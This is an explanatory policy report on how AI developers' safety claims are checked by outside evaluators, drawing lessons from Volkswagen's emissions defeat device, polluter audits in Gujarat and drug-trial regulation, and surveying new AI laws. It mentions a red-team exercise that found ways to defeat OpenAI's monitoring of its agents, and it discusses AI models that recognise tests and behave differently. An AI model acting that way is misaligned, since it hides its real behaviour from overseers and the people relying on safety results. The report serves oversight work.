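METR has six employees inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic will consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier after its current review. Starting new evaluators on small tasks is sensible, but it gives them a reason not to annoy the company during the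 trial period.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The open letter argues against this kind of commercial tie. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

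### Is OpenAI's pilot what Altman promised?

OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members. It acknowledges that METR's assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run will be narrower than METR had proposed.

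Contact with employees is a particular weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticises the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

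Some employees may not want to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will hear less about problems that were left out of the documents.

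Transluce's terms include some useful protections. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because it announced the assessment in advance, people would notice if no report appeared.

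The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Other testers can examine at least the behaviour of a public model, but they can't do that with one that OpenAI uses only internally, so the ban blocks publication of some of the evidence that only an embedded evaluator could provide.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closest to assurance level AAL-2. Transluce gets some of the documents expected at AAL-2 but has only six weeks, which is typical of AAL-1. Neither evaluator has the authority to examine everything, so neither could rule out deliberate deception by the company.

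Closer access has already produced some results. In October METR published the findings of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The embedded assessments at OpenAI will take longer. Apollo's is due to last four months, and Transluce's was to start in early December and should run until about mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment early in 2027 but haven't settled the details.

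## What did independent tests find about manufacturers' own emissions figures?

In 2014, American researchers reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although both passed the official laboratory test. The cars' software could detect the test. Car makers run many of their own tests, as AI developers do, but under government rules. The US government also repeats some of the tests, yet Volkswagen got past both safeguards for years.

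### How a car gets its official figures

Laboratories test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a test cycle, which sets the car's speed for every second. The main American cycle, FTP-75, lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Because the cycle is standardised and public, any suitable laboratory can repeat a manufacturer's test.

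In the United States, manufacturers do most of this testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency then audits the data, according to EPA's *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory*. EPA says it confirms about 15% of all fuel economy test results. The government's consumer page *How Vehicles Are Tested* gives a figure of 15% to 20%.

In the European Union, the manufacturer pays a technical service, usually a testing company, to run or witness the test, and a national authority grants the approval. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the EU and US systems just after the Volkswagen scandal broke. According to ICCT (2015), European authorities did no confirmatory testing of new cars. Only some countries tested cars already on the road, and a bad result had no legal consequences. In the United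 States, manufacturers also had to test customers' cars after 16,000 and 80,000 kilometres, and the EPA could demand tests of cars straight from the assembly line.

Retesting even 15% of the results can deter manufacturers from reporting false figures, because the chance of being caught rises with each one. If the EPA chose results at random and a retest always exposed a false result, a single false result would have an 85% chance of going undetected, but ten would have only about a 20% chance of all going undetected (0.85¹⁰).

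Independent testing can expose a manufacturer's figure that is wrong by mistake. In 2012, Hyundai and Kia had to lower their published fuel economy figures for many of their American models. Machine Design's *Who’s to blame for bogus mpg?* reported that the companies blamed "errors" at their joint testing operations in Korea. Whether or not the errors were innocent, the cars behaved normally, so anyone who repeated the test correctly would have got a different figure.

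### Three diesels on the road

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests that a West Virginia University team ran on three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car is moving. They drove five California routes, including motorways, city traffic and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

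Two of the cars went through the official cycle as well, at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The table gives emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) as multiples of the American limit, which is about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

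| Car | On the road | On the official cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 | 0.5 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 | 0.4 |
| Third car, with urea injection | at or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road | not tested |

The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered the NOx readings, because diesels usually emit more after a cold start. The first Volkswagen emitted more NOx while its particle filter was cleaning itself, but the increase was far too small to explain a factor of 15.

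High emissions on the road did not by themselves prove cheating. The third car also exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the mountain road, and researchers in Europe had already found that diesels there emitted four to seven times the limit on certain routes. The second Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested.

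The EPA and the California Air Resources Board investigated the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions for more than a year. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, which weakens emissions controls in normal driving. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. According to the Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, with NOx emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

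### How the software recognised the test

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the software and leaked technical documents for the engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch. In the later versions it worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software put the car in its clean test mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits. These were so broad that most ordinary trips met them too.
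2. It then compared the distance travelled over time with up to ten stored profiles. One of them closely followed FTP-75.
3. For the three least precise profiles, it also checked the steering. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled the profile out, since nobody needs to steer on rollers.
4. Once the car had strayed from every profile, the software switched to its normal driving mode, with weaker emissions controls.

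This design erred on the side of keeping cars in test mode, which was safer for Volkswagen because a car that left test mode in the laboratory could have failed. Wrongly staying in test mode on the road only made a car run cleaner than necessary.

Repeating the official test could not have exposed this, because the retest followed the speed profile the software was programmed to detect. Even if the EPA had raised its share of retests from 15% to 100%, it would have confirmed every false result. Switching to another standard cycle might not have helped either, since one of the looser stored profiles matched ten different cycles. A regulator might still have exposed the software in the laboratory by using an unpublished speed profile that fell outside all the stored ones, which should have switched off the test mode.

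Regulators had already seen cars that ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. In the early 1990s, some of General Motors' Cadillacs used a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, and it was off during official tests. The company paid an $11 million fine. Contag and colleagues also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its retests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EU was already preparing to add road tests to its approval process before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) describes a working group that was amending the rules to do this, and the EU has since introduced the tests.

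### A gap without cheating

Official figures can also be far too low when manufacturers follow the rules. Under the EU's old test cycle, the NEDC, the gap between official and real-world emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) widened for years. The rules gave manufacturers a lot of leeway. ICCT's 2015 comparison notes that they could test a "representative" car, and that production cars could emit 8% more CO2 than the approved figure. A model approved at 120 grams per kilometre could therefore emit almost 130 and still comply.

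A defeat device makes a car behave differently during an emissions test. With legal optimisation, the manufacturer picks the most favourable test conditions the rules allow, much as an AI developer may report the best result from several effort levels. Because this is legal, punishing companies won't solve the problem, but changing the rules might.

The EU replaced the NEDC in 2017 with a more realistic procedure, the WLTP. It also required fuel consumption monitors in new cars registered from 2021, and told national authorities to check official CO2 values on cars already in use, as the European Commission explains in its first report on real-world emissions. The monitors record fuel used and distance driven during owners' everyday driving, which road tests do not cover. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) uses monitor data from about 8 million cars.

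The Commission concluded from the monitors' data that the WLTP had narrowed the gap. The gap was still 23.7% for petrol cars registered in 2021 and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The average emissions in the table are calculated from these percentages and the published gaps in grams. The figures for plug-in hybrids, which run on both a battery and fuel, come from *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026), a preprint covering 457,303 cars from 2021 to 2023.

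| Type of car | Official CO2 (g/km) | Real-world CO2 (g/km) | Real-world excess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 146 | 181 | 23.7 |
| Diesel | 154 | 181 | 18.1 |
| Plug-in hybrid | 46 | 138 | 200 |

(The preprint calls the gap for plug-in hybrids "approximately 300%", but 138 is three times 46, which makes it 200% more.)

Because the gaps differ by type of car, the official figures also mislead buyers who compare types. The average petrol car officially emits 8 grams less than the average diesel, but the two emit the same amount on the road. Plug-in hybrids emit less than either, but the difference is much smaller than the official figures suggest, probably because the official calculation assumes that owners drive on battery power more than they do.

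The gap is growing for electric cars in the Netherlands, where the research organisation TNO (2025) found that the fleet's real-world energy consumption is rising while its official consumption is falling slightly. TNO attributes the rise largely to heavier cars. A more realistic test has helped with CO2, but the official figures are still inaccurate, and the test may need repeated correction as cars change.

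### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat examined the testers, rather than the test as in the Volkswagen case. The state required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. Everyone involved considered the reports unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

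The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. About half of them kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
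- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks (points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors (%) | 73 | 39 |
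| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks (%) | 19 | 14 |

"Just below" means 75% to 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust, but back-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the dust readings show that some continued.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. So the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the trial.

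About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

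The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers think the changes depend on one another, since a higher fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take the money and invent the readings. More honest reports also needed a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the factories had their electricity or water cut off at least once.

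### What carries over to AI testing

The main lesson from Volkswagen for AI models that can recognise a test is that outsiders who repeat a developer's published safety test, however many times, may confirm a result that doesn't hold in normal use. They learn more by changing the conditions in ways the developer couldn't predict. This needn't be expensive, since the award for the road study was only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Records of ordinary use could serve the same purpose as fuel monitors, but the developer holds them, and outsiders would need access that protects users' privacy.

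A fund that assigns and pays testers could also work for AI, where developers now choose the testers who get early access. Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, both testers measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same procedure, so a large gap was suspicious. With AI models, the harness alone can cause such a gap, so back-checks would only work if both testers used the same setup.

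The West Virginia researchers could test the cars on public roads without Volkswagen's knowledge or help, but the developer of a closed model receives every test question. Contag and colleagues could find the defeat device by reading the software, while a model's weights contain no such readable instructions. Someone had to write Volkswagen's code deliberately, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in normal use would therefore be a reason to distrust the safety result, but not proof of fraud.

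## How do drug regulators check trials that companies run themselves?

Drug regulators rarely repeat a company's trials. The company designs, funds and runs the trials and analyses the results, and the regulator uses those results to decide whether the company can sell the drug. A second set of trials would take years and give hundreds more patients a treatment that may not work. Regulators instead make companies commit to a plan before each trial and hand over the evidence afterwards. This makes a large difference. In one set of antidepressant trials, 94% of those published in medical journals looked positive, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had seen all the trials, judged only 51% of them to be positive.

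### What the FDA gets instead of a second trial

The process has five parts. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) describe the first three in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

1. The company registers every trial it intends to use in an application and files a protocol, which sets out exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. The protocol names the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company can also ask the FDA to agree to the protocol in advance.
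2. After the trial, the company reports the results using the methods in the protocol and submits the raw data.
3. The FDA's statisticians use the raw data to run their own analyses.
4. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and laboratories and compare the original records with what the company submitted.
5. If a company has submitted false data, the FDA can reject its applications and the government can prosecute.

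Inspectors can't visit every hospital in a trial. If one of 12 hospitals invented its data and inspectors visited three at random, they would have a 25% chance of picking that hospital. Their odds improve if they can first search the patient data for hospitals with odd results.

### The European regulator relies more on the company's analysis

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, doesn't routinely get patient data in a form it can easily analyse. Companies send summaries or PDF listings of individual patients, according to the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. The agency can request more under current law.

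Since September 2022, the European Medicines Agency has been running a pilot in which companies voluntarily submit structured patient data. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. Of the participants surveyed, 83% saw some added value for assessing medicines, and 93% saw value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Assessors could answer some questions from the data instead of sending them to the company. Participants thought detailed analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose balance of benefits and risks was in dispute.

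The survey is weak evidence that the EMA makes better decisions with patient data, because it measured opinions and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer. The pilot also found that European regulators need more expertise in statistical programming. It had grown to ten applications by June 2025, according to the EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025). The European Commission has proposed making patient data a standard part of new applications, but the EMA doesn't expect the new law to take effect before 2028.

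The FDA publishes its own reviews, which let outsiders compare the trials reported in journals with the full set. The EMA's policy of publishing companies' clinical reports took effect in 2015, but the part that would make patient data public is not yet in force.

### Half the antidepressant trials succeeded, but the journals hid most failures

Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial:

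| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Journal articles presented 48 of the 51 published trials as successes. In 11 of those 48, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the 11 articles left that result out, and the other two emphasized a more favorable one.

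The researchers also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journals' figure was 11% to 69% higher.

The FDA's data for the published trials alone give 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the published ones.

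All of this evidence came from the companies. The FDA got a more accurate picture from it without repeating any trials, because companies couldn't hide a registered trial or change its primary outcome unnoticed. Any fault in how the companies designed or ran the trials could still have affected the FDA's figures. The results also don't mean that the drugs are ineffective, since the FDA, as Psychiatric News pointed out, had reviewed the unpublished trials too and still approved every drug. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials to journals or journals had rejected them.

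Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, or from 32% to about 21% of the FDA's figure. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared.

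The researchers give much of the credit to public registration. Medical journals began requiring it in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many trials. But the government has enforced that law so weakly that more than $5 billion in fines have gone uncollected.

### Study 329: what the patient records added

In Study 329, the company now called GSK tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents in the 1990s. The 275 patients, at 12 centres, took paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine or a placebo. A 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

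Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had defined a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful. The actual difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and neither was any other efficacy result specified in the protocol.

The article's only significant results came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, these outcomes were part of a plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this and got none.

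The timing matters because the report tested 28 outcomes. If a drug does nothing, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of looking significant in the drug's favour. If the 28 outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

$$1-(1-0.025)^{28}\approx 0.51$$

Real outcomes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a company that can choose its main outcome after seeing the results will often find one that makes the drug look good.

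The company's internal report gave correct efficacy figures, which matched the reanalysis except for relapse rates, because Le Noury and colleagues defined relapse differently. Anyone with the report and the protocol could have seen that the drug had failed. Healy, one of the reanalysts, writes that GSK told the FDA the study was negative. The FDA never approved Paxil for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to patients it wasn't approved for, and most of them had access only to the article.

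The internal report was less reliable on harms. GSK gave the team remote access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, but the system was so awkward that only one person could work through them. The team checked the records of 93 patients who had dropped out or become suicidal, and found 50 adverse events that were missing from the report's listings, 23 of them in patients on paroxetine. A regulator who had read only the company's report would have missed these events. Because the team checked only this group, the 50 events don't show how much was missing across the whole trial. GSK had also used a coding system that allowed suicidal behaviour to be recorded as "emotional lability".

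In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). GSK has maintained that the Study 329 article reflects its authors' honest views. The journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025, and in March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction.

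### Biases that a check of the methods can miss

Company-funded studies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, combined many comparisons of the two groups. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results, and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83). Standard assessments of the studies' methods did not explain the bias.

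Sponsors can influence a result in ways that such assessments don't catch. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including how a sponsor frames the question. For example, a company might run an otherwise flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. Companies may also fund the drugs most likely to work, which could explain part of the 27% without any bias.

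Studies without a commercial sponsor can also be flawed. The US government funded STAR\*D, an influential trial of what to do when a first antidepressant fails. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that the trial's main publications departed from its protocol, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower recovery rates than those in the publications. Researchers with no drug to sell may still want a striking result, so a filed protocol is useful even when no company funds the trial.

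### Invented data in generic-drug testing

Reanalysis works only if the data are real. Makers of generic drugs usually don't have to run large trials. They mainly need to show that their version reaches the bloodstream like the original and stays stable in storage. These tests are small and routine, so plausible numbers are fairly easy to invent.

The Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy submitted false data to the FDA. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee who had investigated the company's data, alerted the agency in 2005. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Some of the false statements concerned stability tests. Staff were supposed to test samples months apart but did some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. The dates in the company's reports did not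 reveal this, so a reviewer who saw only the reports had little chance of noticing.

In another case, French inspectors visited a site in Hyderabad in 2014 run by GVK Biosciences, a company that tested generics for other manufacturers, and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart traces. This had apparently gone on for at least five years, while regulators accepted the site's work on the basis of documents. The EMA recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that depended on the site's studies, although it had no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective.

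### How much of this does AI evaluation have?

Drug regulation is the strongest precedent for relying on a review of a developer's own evidence. But drug reviewers can rely on the company's trials because the company has to commit to a plan, hand over data and admit inspectors. By late 2026, outside evaluators of AI had parts of this, mostly with the developer's permission:

| Check | Drug trials | AI evaluations, late 2026 |
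|---|---|---|
| Plan filed before the test | Required for trials that support a US application | Rare; OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds in advance, but didn't share them |
| Register of tests | Public, with weak enforcement | No general register of tests before they run |
| Detailed data | Routine at the FDA, on request at the EMA | Some, for a few evaluators, by agreement |
| Reanalysis | By the FDA's statisticians | Occasional, as in METR's reviews |
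| Inspection | Regulators have the authority to inspect | Embedded evaluators, on terms agreed with the developer |

A plan filed in advance would be the easiest of these to copy. Before its final tests, a developer could give an outside body a list of the benchmarks, the harness, the effort settings, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. Readers could then see which results were missing from the launch report.

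Filing a plan would be weaker protection for AI tests than it is for drug trials. A developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, look at the scores and then file a plan that suits them, whereas a drug company can hardly run a trial with 275 patients in secret and register it afterwards. The plan would therefore need to cover questions the developer hasn't seen, or come with complete records of earlier runs.

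Another objection to the comparison is that developers may replace a model before a thorough review of it is finished. This is a good argument against an FDA-style review of every release, but not against filing plans and keeping data, which take little time.

Another difference is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and dose, which tells the company what its trials must show. Nobody can list every use of a model that people use for everything from legal advice to hacking. But doctors also prescribed Paxil to patients the FDA had never approved it for, so the difference is one of degree. A developer could also file a plan for a single claim, such as that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, instead of for the whole model.

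Skipping repeat tests is also harder to justify for AI than for drugs, because re-running most benchmarks is quicker and cheaper than repeating a drug trial and puts no patients at risk.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, could detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Filed plans, full transcripts and inspections would not solve this problem.

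## What does the law require, and what follows from a false claim?

None of the laws discussed here requires anyone to re-run a benchmark to check a score that an AI developer has published. Some require developers to test their models for severe risks, describe those tests or hire an auditor. Developers can also be penalised for unsupported claims under separate rules on advertising and false statements, usually after customers have relied on those claims.

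The duties to have a model checked vary a great deal:

| Measure | What it requires | Role of outsiders | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | New tests by the developer | None required | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | New tests by the developer and by outsiders | Test the model, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | New tests, if the European Commission decides to run them | The Commission or its experts test | August 2026 |
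| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Developer reports how far they took part | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, plus a yearly review of compliance | Audit the developer | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers | Can apply for official designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing from developers | Must register to do certain audits | January 2029 |
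| White House accord (voluntary) | A review, apparently of internal controls | Audit the developer | Signed September 2026 |

### Europe: tests by developers, outsiders and the Commission

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them with up-to-date methods. These must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers may do the whole evaluation themselves.

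Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't follow the Code has to show that it complies in some other way. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), goes further than the Act. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well, unless one of two exceptions applies:

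- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the full risk assessment.
- The developer searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A new model qualifies for the exception for similar models only if it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on every one of a set of quick benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no change that would make the model materially more dangerous.

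Luck alone is unlikely to produce a false exemption. Suppose the new model is really two points better on each of three benchmarks, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap between two scores then has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the better model would fail to outscore the reference in about 17% of comparisons. It would fail on all three benchmarks only about 0.5% of the time (0.17³).

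Weak elicitation is more dangerous because it can lower all three scores at once. A developer that tested its new model badly could exempt it from the outside tests that would have exposed the mistake. The Code requires strong elicitation and a safety margin for measurement errors, but the developer judges whether the exception applies.

When outsiders do test a model, the Code gives them better terms than many have had. They should get enough access for the test, including, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Developers also may not store or analyse the testers' questions without permission. (This wouldn't have resolved ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5, since ARC Prize's puzzles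 are not a test of systemic risk.)

The Commission can also test a model itself. Under Article 92 of the Act, its AI Office may do so either to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such a test would work. The European Commission can demand the same access as the developer's employees, including to the weights, source code and servers. It can make the developer switch off logging, which would help keep the test questions secret. Before appointing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the past 12 months, though these don't automatically rule the expert out. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding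 that the developer broke the law.

These powers are much stronger than anything METR or Apollo can negotiate. They come close to what Brundage and colleagues want for assurance level AAL-3, which is the authority to examine anything. But the AI Office doesn't have to use its powers on any particular model, and the Act sets no quota for retests, whereas American regulators routinely repeat a share of car makers' tests.

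### American states: disclosure first, audits later

California's SB 53 requires a large developer, before it releases a new frontier model, to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the second requirement by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Advocates had wanted mandatory audits in both states, but neither final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

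Illinois adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers will then have to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the law. The auditor therefore reviews what the company has done and doesn't have to run new tests on a model.

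The audit could still have consequences, because the enrolled bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, also requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. An auditor can check whether promised outside tests took place before every release, but will have trouble showing a breach if the framework promises only "appropriate" precautions. Stelling and colleagues' low scores for existing safety policies suggest that this problem will be common.

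California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. A designated organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI's contracts with testers already include this condition.

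The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law. They may not have financial or business ties that would be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

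Both laws may prepare for a later duty to be audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". For now, a developer's main incentive to use SB 813 is that if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the developer passed an audit under the new standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

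### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

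An auditor of internal controls would check whether a company follows its own procedures, so the check would be closer to the Illinois audit than to an independent test. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded evaluators in October and November, but both companies had pledged to bring them in before signing the accord, so the announcements are not clear evidence that it is working.

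### Advertising claims need evidence

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out this principle, called advertising substantiation, in a policy statement in the 1980s. What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement implies a particular level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", the company must have at least that level of proof.

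The FTC can therefore act against a claim that lacks evidence without first proving it false. But the evidence doesn't have to come from an outsider. A developer that ran a benchmark competently and kept its records would usually have a reasonable basis for saying what the model scored.
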